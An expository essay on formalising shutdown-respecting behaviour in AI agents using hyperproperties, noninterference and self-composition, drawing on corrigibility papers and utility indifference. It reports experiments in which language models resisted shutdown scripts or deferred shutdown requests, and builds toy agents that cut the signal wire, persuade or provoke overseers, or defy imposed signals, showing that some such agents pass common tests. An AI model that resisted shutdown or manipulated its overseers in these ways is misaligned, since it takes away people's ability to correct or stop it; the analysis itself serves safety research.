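# Shutdown-respecting behavior as a property that compares executions of an AI system

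## Shutdown signals and properties that compare executions

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators tell it to, does not try to prevent or provoke the order, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the problem this form in 2024, as Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Earlier versions appeared about a decade before that, in work on agents that would tolerate correction by their builders.

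A similar problem arises in computer security, where researchers have studied requirements such as "the public output of this program must not depend on its secret input" since the 1970s. Checking such a requirement takes more than watching the program run once, because the checker has to compare that execution with what the program would have done given a different secret. Part of the shutdown problem requires the same kind of comparison. An agent "does nothing to prevent the order" if its conduct makes no difference to whether the order is given, and checking this means comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

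### Why a utility maximizer has reason to resist

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. An expected-utility maximizer chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that, for almost any utility function, such an agent can score higher by continuing to operate than by stopping, so it favors actions that keep it running. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct for this to happen. For example, an agent whose utility counts delivered parcels would favor staying on because it will deliver more parcels that way.

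Simple machines pose no problem because none of their available actions affect the switch. Problems arise when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. Soares and colleagues also rejected the obvious fix of penalizing deception and obstruction in the utility function, because it leaves the original incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to find methods that the definition of "deception" misses.

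How much resistance to expect in practice is disputed. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so it may not resist shutdown even if survival would help it achieve one of them. He also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that their next request would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the effect in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophic cases, which seems fair. But his objections concern how often resistance will occur, and a developer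 who wants to rule it out still has to define it.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues used a model with three steps. The agent first takes an action a1 from a finite set A1. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent receives one observation o from a finite set O. The subset Press of O contains the observations that reveal the button was pressed. Finally, the agent takes an action a2 from a set A2, which includes at least one way of shutting down.

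The agent assigns probability p(o ; a1) to observing o after taking the action a1. This probability depends on a1, so the first action can change the chance of a press, which is the source of the whole problem. The agent plans backwards by first finding, for every a1 and o, the second action a2 that maximizes its utility U(a1, o, a2). It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given those later choices.

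Two utility functions go into U. The first, U_N, is the programmers' initial attempt to state their goals for normal operation, and it may contain mistakes. The second, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues took U_S as given while admitting that this is unrealistic: an agent halfway through constructing a building should perhaps not let go of the heavy machinery the moment the signal arrives. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single U that meets five desiderata:

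1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The natural first attempt, which uses U_N when there is no press and U_S when there is one, fails because it can give the agent a reason to influence whether the programmers press. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the programmers will press with probability 0.5, and U_S gives a proper shutdown the value c. The agent can distract the programmers, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1 but reduces the value of normal operation to 9. Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, and distracting them is worth 0.9 ×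 9 + 0.1 × c, so distraction is better whenever c is below 7.75. Now suppose the agent can instead provoke them, which raises the probability of a press to 0.9 and also reduces the value of normal operation to 9. Provocation is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c, which is better than leaving them alone whenever c is above 10.25.

Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent will accept a loss to prevent a shutdown press if the reward for shutdown is too low, and to cause one if the reward is too high, possibly by deliberately doing harm so that the programmers press the button. As the loss required for manipulation falls, the safe range between the two thresholds shrinks toward a single number, 10 in this example. A constant reward cannot keep matching that number, because the value of normal operation changes as the agent works. They therefore turned to a correcting term called utility indifference,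 but acknowledged that it did not meet all five desiderata and left the problem open. A decade later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposed a set of values and claimed that it meets all five, even when the agent sees only part of its environment and acts over many steps.

### Runs, sets of runs and pairs of runs

The vocabulary for comparing executions comes mainly from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). A run is the sequence of inputs, states and actions in one complete execution of a system. Clarkson and Schneider call this a "trace". They treat every run as infinite by having a run that halts repeat its last state forever, so an agent that has shut down still has an infinite run. They model a system as the set of all runs it can produce.

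A trace property is a requirement that each run either meets or violates, regardless of the other runs. Formally, it is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file. An auditor can tell from the log of a single run whether that run broke the rule.

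A hyperproperty is a requirement on a system's whole set of executions, formally defined as the set of systems that meet it. For example, a service contract might promise a mean response time of at most one second over all executions. Whether an execution with a ten-second delay breaches the contract depends on how fast the other executions are. If the contract instead limited the mean response time within each execution, it would be a trace property.

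Among hyperproperties, 2-safety properties are the easiest to refute. "Safety" here means the absence of some bad event that can be observed in finite time and that nothing later can undo. For the network rule, the bad event is one partial run containing a file read and then a network write. For a 2-safety property, it is at most a pair of finite partial runs, and any system that can produce both violates the property, whatever else it can do. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a tax program that files the user's return and also sends billing information to the vendor. One 2-safety property for this program would be that two customers who differ only in their private finances generate the same billing record. Showing a violation requires comparing two records, since neither is enough alone. The response-time contract is not a 2-safety property, because enough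 fast runs can always offset two slow ones.

Other hyperproperties, called for-all-exists properties, require certain runs to be possible: for every run, there must be another run related to it in a stated way. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule determining which. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If runs are removed until the system always outputs the secret bit, the requirement fails even though no new behavior has been added. Removing runs can never violate a trace property or a 2-safety property.

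Hyperproperties also arise outside security. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) counts robustness as one, since it requires that a disturbance not push a system far from the course it would otherwise have taken. He also includes error-resistant codes, in which different messages must produce code words that differ in some minimum number of places.

### A leak that no single run shows

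Noninterference requires that changing one designated input leave designated outputs unchanged. Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, trace the idea to a 1976 definition by Cohen. Under that definition, an output strongly depends on an input if two executions that differ only in that input can produce different values for the output. Security then means that certain outputs do not depend on certain inputs.

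For deterministic programs Smith gives a compact version. Sort the program's variables into secret and public ones. The program satisfies noninterference if any two starting memories that agree on the public variables lead to final memories that also agree on the public variables, provided that both runs terminate. The following program, a standard example that Smith takes from Denning, copies the last bit of `secret` into the public variable `leak`:

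```
if (secret % 2 == 0) leak = 0;
else leak = 1;
```

Change one digit and the leak is gone:

```
if (secret % 2 == 0) leak = 1;
else leak = 1;
```

The first program fails the definition. If it runs once with `secret` starting at 6 and once with `secret` starting at 7, with `leak` starting at 0 both times, the public variable ends at 0 in one run and at 1 in the other. The second program passes because the public variable always ends at 1.

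When the secret is 7, both programs go from the memory (secret 7, leak 0) to the memory (secret 7, leak 1), so a log of the variables' values looks the same for the program that leaks and the one that does not. The run from 6 doesn't reveal the leak either, because a program that always sets `leak` to 0 would produce the same run. Every run of the leaking program is therefore also a run of some harmless program, so any test that judges runs one at a time and passes all harmless programs must also pass every run of the leaking program.

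Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, show how this defeats a monitor that watches a program while it executes. In their example, a public variable starts at 0, and the program sets it to 1 only if a secret bit is 1. When the bit is 0, the assignment never happens, so the monitor has nothing to flag, but an observer who sees the public 0 still learns the secret. They conclude that confidentiality is a property of the set of all executable paths, not of any single path.

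The definition also depends on what the observer can see. Smith's version compares only runs that terminate, so it accepts a program that loops forever unless `secret` is 0, even though anyone who can tell whether the program has halted learns something about `secret`. He reproduces another program that in theory does the same amount of work for every secret but took twice as long on a particular server when the secret was 0. Stricter definitions count halting or elapsed time as outputs.

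Researchers have already applied this vocabulary to AI systems. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small formal language for writing programs that call language models, and a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof covers the code that surrounds the model.

### What the shutdown requirements compare

Clarkson and Schneider wrote about security policies and performance guarantees, but their definitions can also be used to sort shutdown requirements by how many runs an evaluator needs to see.

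Whether an agent stops when told can be judged from a single execution. The judge finds the shutdown signal in the run and looks at what the agent did next. Current tests work this way. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and scored 63,000 replies from seven models, which had a tool for checking whether a request carried the operator's signature. Each verdict rests on one reply to one request, and the reported percentages summarize many such verdicts. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two benchmarks of software tasks, and in 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The worst single result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

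Even a single-run requirement must be worded carefully. A violation of "stop at the next step" can be detected from a finite log, but a violation of "stop eventually" cannot, because the agent might still stop later. Biyani and colleagues counted a request to postpone as a failure, and in the developer conversations, 18.5% of the failures they annotated were replies that accepted the order but chose the option to defer. The requirement must also define what counts as a shutdown signal. When the researchers removed the signature check and planted shutdown requests inside data files, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases.

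Checking whether an agent follows the rule "Do not vary with whether shutdown is coming" requires comparing at least two runs. Suppose an agent copies its files to a second server an hour before a scheduled shutdown. It may be trying to survive, or it may copy its files every evening. We can't tell which from that evening's log alone, but we might be able to if we compared it with the log from an evening when no shutdown was scheduled.

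Testing "do not influence the signal" also requires comparing more than one run. Suppose the agent sends its overseer (the person or mechanism that decides whether to send the signal) a reassuring report, and no signal comes. Whether the report made the difference depends on what the overseer would have done without it. In the language of noninterference, this requirement treats the agent's conduct as the input and the signal as the output, whereas the previous requirement treats the prospect of shutdown as the input and the agent's conduct as the output. Some influence is harmless. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that takes extra care to make a subagent obedient may lower the chance of a shutdown signal simply because the programmers are rightly reassured.

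The five desiderata are stated in terms of incentives, so they do not quite express any of this. U gives an incentive for one action over another when the first has higher expected utility, which is a fact about the agent's calculations. *Human Control* (2023) offers a definition in terms of behavior instead, because behavior is easier to test and requires neither access to the agent's internals nor the assumption that it maximizes utility. The wording of the desiderata has since varied between the two. *Core Safety Values* labels the second desideratum "no shutdown-prevention incentives" but then states that the agent must not stop humans from pressing the button. An agent could meet that requirement and still have the incentive, for instance if it wanted to interfere but lacked the means.

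Once the requirements concern behavior, three matters decide whether they are well-posed, that is, whether they give a definite verdict on every system.

Papers on shutdown differ in which runs they compare. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) states that an agent of his design is indifferent to the probability of some event, and explains this as the agent making the same earlier decisions for different values of the event. The statement compares runs with different forecasts, while the explanation compares runs with different outcomes. Soares and colleagues compare their agent with a different agent, one that maximizes U_N and believes the shutdown button will not be pressed. Assessing an agent's influence on the signal also requires comparing runs in which it acts differently. This is difficult because a deterministic agent in a fixed situation takes only one first action, so its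 set of runs doesn't include an alternative unless someone imposes a different action from outside.

A shutdown signal seldom arrives without other information, so a definition that compares runs with and without the signal has to specify what else stays the same. In the recorded developer conversations, Biyani and colleagues found 2.7% non-compliance with a bare order to stop, and 0.3% when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and that the model's changes would go unused. An overseer who presses the button also usually has a reason, and the agent may have seen the same evidence. The definition has to specify whether that evidence stays the same in the run without a press. It also has to specify whether the overseer stays the same, since under the definition in *Human Control* an agent counts as safe to instruct only relative to a particular human and interaction.

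Smith's definition compares memories at the end of a run. For shutdown, the comparison has to stop earlier, because an agent that obeys the signal will behave differently afterward from one that never received it, and requiring the two to match throughout would forbid obedience. The comparison could stop when the overseer decides to send the signal, when the signal is sent, or when the agent first observes it. The choice matters because an agent that sees the overseer walking toward the button may change its plans before the signal is sent.

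## Running an agent beside a copy of itself

Software tools have long been able to check a rule against every run of a program, one run at a time. Self-composition lets the same tools compare two runs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, proposed it as an alternative to the type systems then in common use for enforcing noninterference, which rejected many programs that leaked nothing. The method has four steps:

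1. Copy the program.
2. Rename every variable in the copy, so that the two halves share nothing.
3. Assume that the chosen inputs have equal values in the two halves at the start.
4. Run one half and then the other, and assert that the chosen outputs have equal values at the end.

For Denning's leaking program, which copies the last bit of `secret` into the public variable `leak`, the result is:

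```
if (secret % 2 == 0) leak = 0;
else leak = 1;
if (secret2 % 2 == 0) leak2 = 0;
else leak2 = 1;
```

The assumption is that `leak` equals `leak2` at the start, and the assertion is that they are still equal at the end. The two secrets may differ. If `secret` is 6 and `secret2` is 7, the program finishes with `leak` at 0 and `leak2` at 1, so the assertion fails. This single run of the doubled program reveals the leak, which no single run of the original program can do.

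The halves share no variables, so neither can affect the other, and the runs of the doubled program are exactly the pairs of runs of the original. Clarkson and Schneider proved the general result that for any 2-safety property of a system, the doubled system has a safety property that holds in exactly the same cases. Requirements that compare more runs need more copies. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all k across its runs, which takes k copies to check. The main drawback is size, since a system with 1,000 states has 1,000,000 pairs of states.

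Step 3 can use an assumption other than equal inputs. Barthe and colleagues describe a program that compares a code typed by the user with a secret PIN and sets a public flag to show whether they match. It fails noninterference because two runs with the same typed code and different PINs can set the flag differently. But a login check has to reveal whether the code is right, so they changed the assumption to cover only pairs of runs in which the typed code matches the PIN in both or in neither. The program then passes. The choice of assumption specifies which information a program may act on, which matters for shutdown because an obedient agent has to act on the signal.

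### Four agents and one button

The shutdown papers discussed so far do not use self-composition. The following example applies it to a deliberately small system. The example combines the two sets of definitions and is not a published result.

An overseer initially wishes to stop an agent (b = 1) or to let it continue (b = 0). The agent cannot see b. It takes a first action, the overseer sends the shutdown signal or doesn't, the signal travels along a wire, and the agent takes a second action:

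```
a1 = work;              // or: cut, persuade, provoke
sent = b;
if (a1 == persuade) sent = 0;
if (a1 == provoke)  sent = 1;
received = sent;
if (a1 == cut) received = 0;
if (received == 1) a2 = halt;
else a2 = work;
```

The four agents differ only in the first line. The obedient agent gets on with its work. The wire-cutter cuts the wire, so nothing the overseer sends gets through. The persuader talks the overseer out of pressing the button, and the provoker behaves so badly that the overseer presses it whatever b was. All four halt if the signal reaches them. Each agent has two runs, one for each value of b:

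| Agent | b | First action | Sent | Received | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0 | work | 0 | 0 | work |
| Obedient | 1 | work | 1 | 1 | halt |
| Wire-cutter | 0 | cut | 0 | 0 | work |
| Wire-cutter | 1 | cut | 1 | 0 | work |
| Persuader | 0 | persuade | 0 | 0 | work |
| Persuader | 1 | persuade | 0 | 0 | work |
| Provoker | 0 | provoke | 1 | 1 | halt |
| Provoker | 1 | provoke | 1 | 1 | halt |

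Five requirements seem reasonable at first sight:

1. Halt on receipt: if the signal reaches the agent, the agent halts at its next action.
2. Halt on sending: if the overseer sends the signal, the agent halts at its next action.
3. Same until receipt: the agent acts the same for b = 0 and b = 1 until the signal reaches it in either run.
4. Same throughout: the agent acts the same for b = 0 and b = 1 over the whole run. This is full noninterference, with b as the input and the agent's conduct as the output.
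5. Availability: at every point before shutdown, a run in which the signal arrives and a run in which it does not both remain possible.

Availability needs two clarifications here. "Possible" means possible given what the agent has done and seen so far, which leaves b open. And since this overseer decides only once, the points that count are those up to the decision. The results are:

| Requirement | Obedient | Wire-cutter | Persuader | Provoker |
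|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on receipt | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Halt on sending | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same until receipt | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same throughout | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Availability | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Halt on receipt is the closest of the five to what current tests measure, but it doesn't distinguish between these agents. The wire-cutter and the persuader never receive a signal, so they never have to obey one. The wire-cutter fails halt on sending because its run for b = 1 contains a signal and no halt. The persuader passes because its overseer never sends a signal. An auditor reading the logs could mistake the persuader for a well-behaved agent with a satisfied overseer.

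A request can also fail to produce a shutdown when the wire is intact. *Human Control* represents the human's request, the agent's decision to comply and the shutdown as three separate variables. It can therefore describe an agent that decides to comply but can't, because it has already created subagents that keep running. It can also describe an overseer who shuts the agent down without waiting for its decision.

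The "same throughout" condition gives the wrong answer for every agent in the table. The obedient agent fails because b affects what it does, which is the purpose of a button. The wire-cutter passes because it works whatever the value of b, and the provoker passes because it halts whatever the value of b. Noninterference suits secrets because nobody should be able to act on them, but an overseer sends a shutdown signal to have an effect. Training agents to meet full noninterference from the signal would reward them for ignoring it or making it irrelevant.

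The PIN example suggests repairing the requirement by comparing the two copies only while they have received the same signals. The obedient agent then passes, because its copies act differently only after one has received the signal and the other has not. But this repaired requirement is just "same until receipt", which all four agents meet.

That leaves availability as the only requirement that the persuader and the provoker fail. Researchers disagree about whether the provoker should fail. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps the traditional rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad drops that rule because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent might discover a dangerous fault in itself and report it, knowing that any sensible overseer will then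 press the button. It would fail availability just as the provoker does, because no run without a signal remains possible after the report. Someone who agrees with Thorstad could keep only the half of the requirement that says a run in which the signal arrives must remain possible. The provoker would then pass, while the wire-cutter and the persuader would still fail.

Meeting all the sensible requirements does not guarantee a good agent. A contrarian agent could talk the overseer into doing the opposite of what they first wished, so that `sent` becomes 1 - b. It halts whenever the signal comes, its first action is the same for both values of b, and both outcomes remain possible. It therefore gets the same results as the obedient agent on all five requirements, but it stops exactly when the overseer originally wanted it to continue. Availability requires only that the signal can be either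 sent or not sent, not that it follows the overseer's original wishes.

*Human Control* also describes an agent that manipulates the human and then does the opposite of what the human asks. It still shuts down when it should, because it has worked out what the human really values. A contrarian modified in this way would halt exactly when b = 1, just as the obedient agent does, but it would fail both halt on receipt and halt on sending. It also behaves well only if the human's wishes stay the same. In the paper's example, if the human comes to want only to be obeyed, this agent yields an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

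### Which requirements a doubled system can check

Halt on receipt and halt on sending are trace properties, so checking them doesn't require a second copy of the agent. Both include a deadline ("at its next action"), so a finite log can show a violation. Without the deadline, they would resemble what Clarkson and Schneider call guaranteed service, the rule that a system must eventually satisfy every request. That rule is still a trace property, but no finite log can show a violation of it.

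Leaving out the deadline also lets the agent resist. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it navigates to a designated shutdown state. The paper acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a while, and may even influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. A deadline rules out indefinite delay, but it has to leave enough time for the agent to put down any heavy machinery and, for halt on sending, for the signal to arrive.

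Same until receipt and same throughout are 2-safety properties, so self-composition can check them. The checker doubles the eight-line program, renames the second copy's variables, and sets b to 0 in one copy and to 1 in the other. Everything else starts out equal, including the agent and how the overseer reacts to it. To check same throughout, the checker asserts that `a1` and `a2` equal their renamed counterparts. With the obedient agent, one copy ends up working and the other halted, and this pair of runs is enough to show that the property is violated.

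Availability is a for-all-exists property. For every run and every point in it before the decision, there must be other runs that match it up to that point and then have each possible outcome. A doubled system can't check this by asserting something about each pair of runs, because removing runs can violate availability but never a 2-safety property. For example, suppose the obedient agent's run for b = 1 is deleted, as if its overseer never wished to stop it. The signal then never arrives, so the reduced system fails availability, but it still meets every assertion that holds for all pairs of runs in the full system, and the same problem remains with more copies.

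The same example shows that availability depends on the overseer as well as the agent, because the obedient agent behaves identically in both systems but passes in only one. Before blaming an agent for a failure of availability, an evaluator needs to know that the overseer would have been willing to press the button if the agent had behaved differently.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) note in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* that self-composition does not cover requirements that mix "for all runs" with "there is a run", and they instead treat the search for the matching run as a game. Barthe and colleagues had earlier extended their method to some requirements of this kind. For programs with several possible outcomes, they require that whenever the first copy finishes, the second copy finishes with matching outputs in at least one of the futures open at that moment.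 Checking this requires a logic that can describe branching futures, and they point out that linear temporal logic, which describes one run at a time, cannot express the condition.

This machinery is unnecessary for the four agents, because a reader can list and inspect both runs of each. With a larger system, a tester may watch a thousand runs in which no signal arrives and still not know whether one could have. Clarkson and Schneider give a requirement of the same form, that at least one run from each initial state must terminate. No finite set of observations can refute such a requirement, because a run not yet observed might be the one it requires. Evidence against availability therefore has to come from how the system works, for example from finding that the wire has been cut.

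### Comparing runs that end at different times

The obedient agent halts in one run and keeps working in the other, so a checker needs a rule for comparing a finished run with an unfinished one. In *Property Directed Self Composition*, Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2019) follow Clarkson and Schneider in letting a finished run repeat its last state, so the halted copy stays in that state while the other continues. If the two copies must behave the same throughout, the assertion fails at the first step where one works and the other does not.

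"Same until receipt" also needs a rule for when to stop comparing. The checker can add a variable that changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the signal reaches the agent in either copy, and ignore any differences after that. If it waited for the signal to arrive in both copies, it would compare an agent that had obeyed the signal with one that had not received it, and would fail the obedient agent.

Treating a halt as a visible difference is a choice. Clarkson and Schneider restate a definition by Zdancewic and Myers under which two runs count as equivalent if one is just the beginning of the other, so the definition ignores any information that a program reveals by stopping. If halting means only that the agent takes no further actions, the obedient agent's run for b = 1 is the beginning of its run for b = 0, and the agent would meet even the "same throughout" requirement. Full noninterference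 would then allow the agent to halt when told to, but it would be a poor requirement because it would also allow an agent to stop only when the overseer wants it to continue. It would also rule out an agent that lowers a crane's load before stopping, because lowering the load is an action that does not occur in the other run.

Two runs can also get out of step long before either ends. Shemer and colleagues give the example of a program that inserts a secret number into a public array. A first loop counts positions until it finds the right place, so the number of rounds depends on the secret. A second loop continues the count to the end of the array, so the final count does not reveal the secret. If the two copies move in lock-step, one leaves the first loop while the other is still searching, and their counts differ for a time before ending up equal. To prove that the final counts are equal,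 the checker must then track this temporary difference, which the simple facts available to it cannot describe. Shemer and colleagues' algorithm finds a schedule in which one copy sometimes waits for the other, so that the counts agree at every step.

In that example, the schedule affects only how hard the proof is, because the requirement concerns the final output. Shutdown requirements concern what the agent does along the way, so how the two runs are lined up can change the verdict. Suppose an agent spends one extra step rereading its instructions in one run and otherwise takes the same actions in the same order. A step-by-step comparison would show a difference from that point on. Beutner and Finkbeiner let the user mark observation points, such as the moments when a program produces output, and compare the runs only there. For an agent, this would mean comparing the first outward action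 in each run, then the second, and so on. The rereading agent would pass, but so would an agent that delays every report by an hour when someone is planning to shut it down, unless the definition also counts time as an output.

### Imposing the signal from outside

Halt on sending applies only if the overseer sends the signal. The persuader always prevents this, so its runs don't show what it would do if the signal came anyway. A defiant persuader also talks the overseer out of pressing, but would ignore the signal if it arrived. Its program is the ordinary persuader's with the last two lines replaced by `a2 = work`. Both agents have the same two runs, so they get the same result on all five requirements. No hyperproperty can distinguish them, because every hyperproperty is a requirement on a system's set of runs.

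*Human Control* draws the distinction by defining obedience in two ways. In its notation, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. An agent is obedient "on distribution" if

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0,

that is, if a request without a shutdown has no chance of occurring in the ordinary course of events. Both persuaders meet this condition because the request itself never occurs. An agent is obedient without qualification if

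P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The expression do(H = 0) means that someone sets the request from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and lets the consequences follow. In the eight-line program, this means replacing the three lines that determine `sent` with `sent = 1`. The ordinary persuader, the obedient agent and the provoker then halt, while the defiant persuader keeps working. The wire-cutter also keeps working, because the signal still has to travel along the wire.

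The result depends on where the tester intervenes. If the tester sets `received = 1` instead, the wire-cutter halts, because the signal doesn't have to cross the cut wire. Intervening at the receiving end tests how the agent reacts to a signal, and intervening at the sending end also tests whether the agent has left the channel intact. In either case, the tester is examining a modified system, in which obedience is an ordinary trace property again. The tester doesn't need a second copy but must be able to impose the signal.

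Obedience under intervention implies obedience on distribution, but the converse does not hold, as the defiant persuader shows. *Human Control* uses a theorem about changes in the human to explain why disobedience matters even if it never occurs. It calls an agent non-obstructive if the human does at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down, even after a change in their values and behavior. It calls a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed is worse in expectation. The theorem is that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that do not undermine vigilance.

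The proof that obedience is necessary starts with a situation in which the agent would ignore an imposed request. Suppose the human changes so that they do make the request in that situation, and being ignored harms them so much that they would have been better off shutting the agent down. The defiant persuader is safe only as long as its persuasion works, and a new overseer might be harder to persuade. Because the theorem covers every such change, however improbable, it requires obedience with probability 1. A developer who cared only about likely changes could accept a lower probability of obedience.

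### A requirement that every agent meets

Same until receipt is the most literal version of the idea that an agent should act the same whether or not shutdown is coming. All four agents meet it, and so would any agent in their place, because the line that sets `a1` does not use b and the two copies therefore begin with the same action. Even an agent that started by copying itself to a hundred servers would meet it.

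The argument extends to systems with any number of steps, under two conditions. The agent must be deterministic, choosing each action on the basis of what it has done and seen so far. And the overseer's wish must make no difference to what the agent sees until the signal arrives. At the start, the agent has seen the same things in both copies, so it takes the same action in both. Since the wish has not yet affected anything visible to the agent, it then sees the same result in both copies and again takes the same action. This continues, step by step, until the signal reaches it in one of them. The proof uses no facts about the agent's goals, so passing the test provides no evidence about them. (For an agent that acts at random, the two copies would also have to share their random draws.)

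The requirement rules out some agents when the second condition fails and the agent gets advance notice. This is common in practice. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, for example, the models received a warning before the request that would trigger the shutdown script. A lookout that cuts the wire only if it sees the overseer walking toward the button fails the requirement, because it works when b = 0 and cuts the wire when b = 1. The original wire-cutter still passes, although it cuts the wire even when nobody wants to stop it and leaves its overseer just as powerless when b = 1. An agent that lowers its crane's load to the ground when it sees the overseer coming also fails.

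A useful version of the requirement therefore has to vary something the agent knows before it acts and keep the rest of its evidence fixed. One candidate is the probability the agent assigns to shutdown. An agent that cuts the wire because it expects a signal would have no reason to cut it if it were certain that no signal was coming.

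## Choosing the same action whatever the chance of shutdown

Forecast invariance requires that an agent's choices before the signal stay the same when only the probability of shutdown changes. For example, it rules out an agent that would cut the wire if it put the chance of shutdown at 90% but would get on with its work at 10%.

### One decision procedure in two environments

The comparison runs one decision procedure, the rule that turns what the agent knows into actions, in two environments. Both environments offer the same actions, give the agent the same observations before the signal and respond to its actions in the same way. They differ only in the probability of shutdown. The procedure is forecast invariant if it chooses the same actions in both until the signal arrives.

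This is not yet a hyperproperty, because it concerns two systems rather than the runs of one. Pooling their runs would not help, because a run records what happened but not how likely it was. The pooled runs of the agent above would include some with cutting and some with working, and we could not tell which forecast led to which action.

The remedy is to add an initial step that chooses the environment and records the forecast:

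```
forecast = 0.1;          // or: 0.9
if (forecast > 0.5) a1 = cut;
else a1 = work;
```

The program is the same as before, except that the overseer now wishes to stop the agent with probability `forecast`. This makes the two environments one system, and for an agent that does not act at random, forecast invariance is a 2-safety property of that system. (This follows from Clarkson and Schneider's definitions and is not a published result.) To check it by self-composition, a tester sets the forecast to 0.1 in one copy and 0.9 in the other, keeps everything else the agent can see equal, and asserts that the two copies act the same until a signal reaches either of them. The agent above fails this test, which varies a forecast the agent can see. Every agent passed "same until receipt" because that requirement varied a wish the agent could not see.

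The original wire-cutter satisfies forecast invariance because it cuts the wire whatever the forecast, so the condition does not rule out resisting shutdown. The condition is useful because it requires an agent to act the same way when shutdown is likely as when shutdown is impossible. A utility maximizer that is sure no shutdown signal will come leaves the wire alone if cutting it would reduce its utility at all, so a forecast-invariant one must also leave it alone when shutdown is likely.

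Changing only the probability of shutdown is difficult. Thorstad argues that a request to stop should make an agent think catastrophe is more likely if it continues, and that many agents would then favor shutdown. A tester who compares runs with and without a request therefore changes the apparent danger of continuing as well as the apparent chance of shutdown.

### Armstrong's corrected utility

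Armstrong designed an agent with this property in 2010. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Normally the AI would have to take control of the explosives or the person before it could safely defect. If it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do this, and the detonator would still work. But a developer can't set the two values equal by hand without knowing how much the AI values defection, and a developer who knew that would remove the motive. Armstrong instead uses the AI's own utility function to calculate the correction that makes them equal.

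Let X be an event with two outcomes. If X = 1, the detonator very probably goes off, and if X = 0 it does not. Armstrong sorts all possible worlds into groups, so that two worlds are in the same group E if they have the same history up to X. Each group has a part E1, where X = 1, and a part E0, where X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the worlds in each part, weighted by probability. If u is the original utility function, the corrected function v is:

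- v = u in worlds where X = 0 or where X never takes place;
- v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) in worlds where X = 1.

For example, suppose after a certain history the worlds with X = 0 are worth 10 or 6 with equal probability, and the worlds with X = 1 are worth 3 or 1 with equal probability. The averages are 8 and 2, so the correction adds 6 to each world with X = 1. Those worlds are now worth 9 or 7, which also averages 8. The difference of 2 between them remains, so the AI still has a preference about what happens after X = 1.

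If p is the probability that X = 1, the corrected value of this group is p × 8 + (1 − p) × 8, which is 8 for every p. The worlds in a group share a history before X, so any evidence that rules out one of them rules out all of them, and the AI cannot tell them apart. Its decisions before X therefore depend only on the values of whole groups, which p does not affect. This gives Armstrong's theorem, that the AI makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p.

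Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement for X, so that the AI cannot affect the probability that X = 1. One practical reason is that an AI cannot track every possible history separately. Armstrong instead lets it apply a single average correction to a batch of histories and refine the correction later. His proof that this works assumes that X = 1 is equally likely after every history in the batch. A shutdown button breaks this assumption if the AI can make a press more likely after some histories than others, for example by persuading or provoking the overseer.

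The other reason is that the correction can become undefined. If the AI works out that X = 0 is impossible, averaging over E0 requires dividing zero by zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that is certain X will be 1.

### A correction term for the shutdown button

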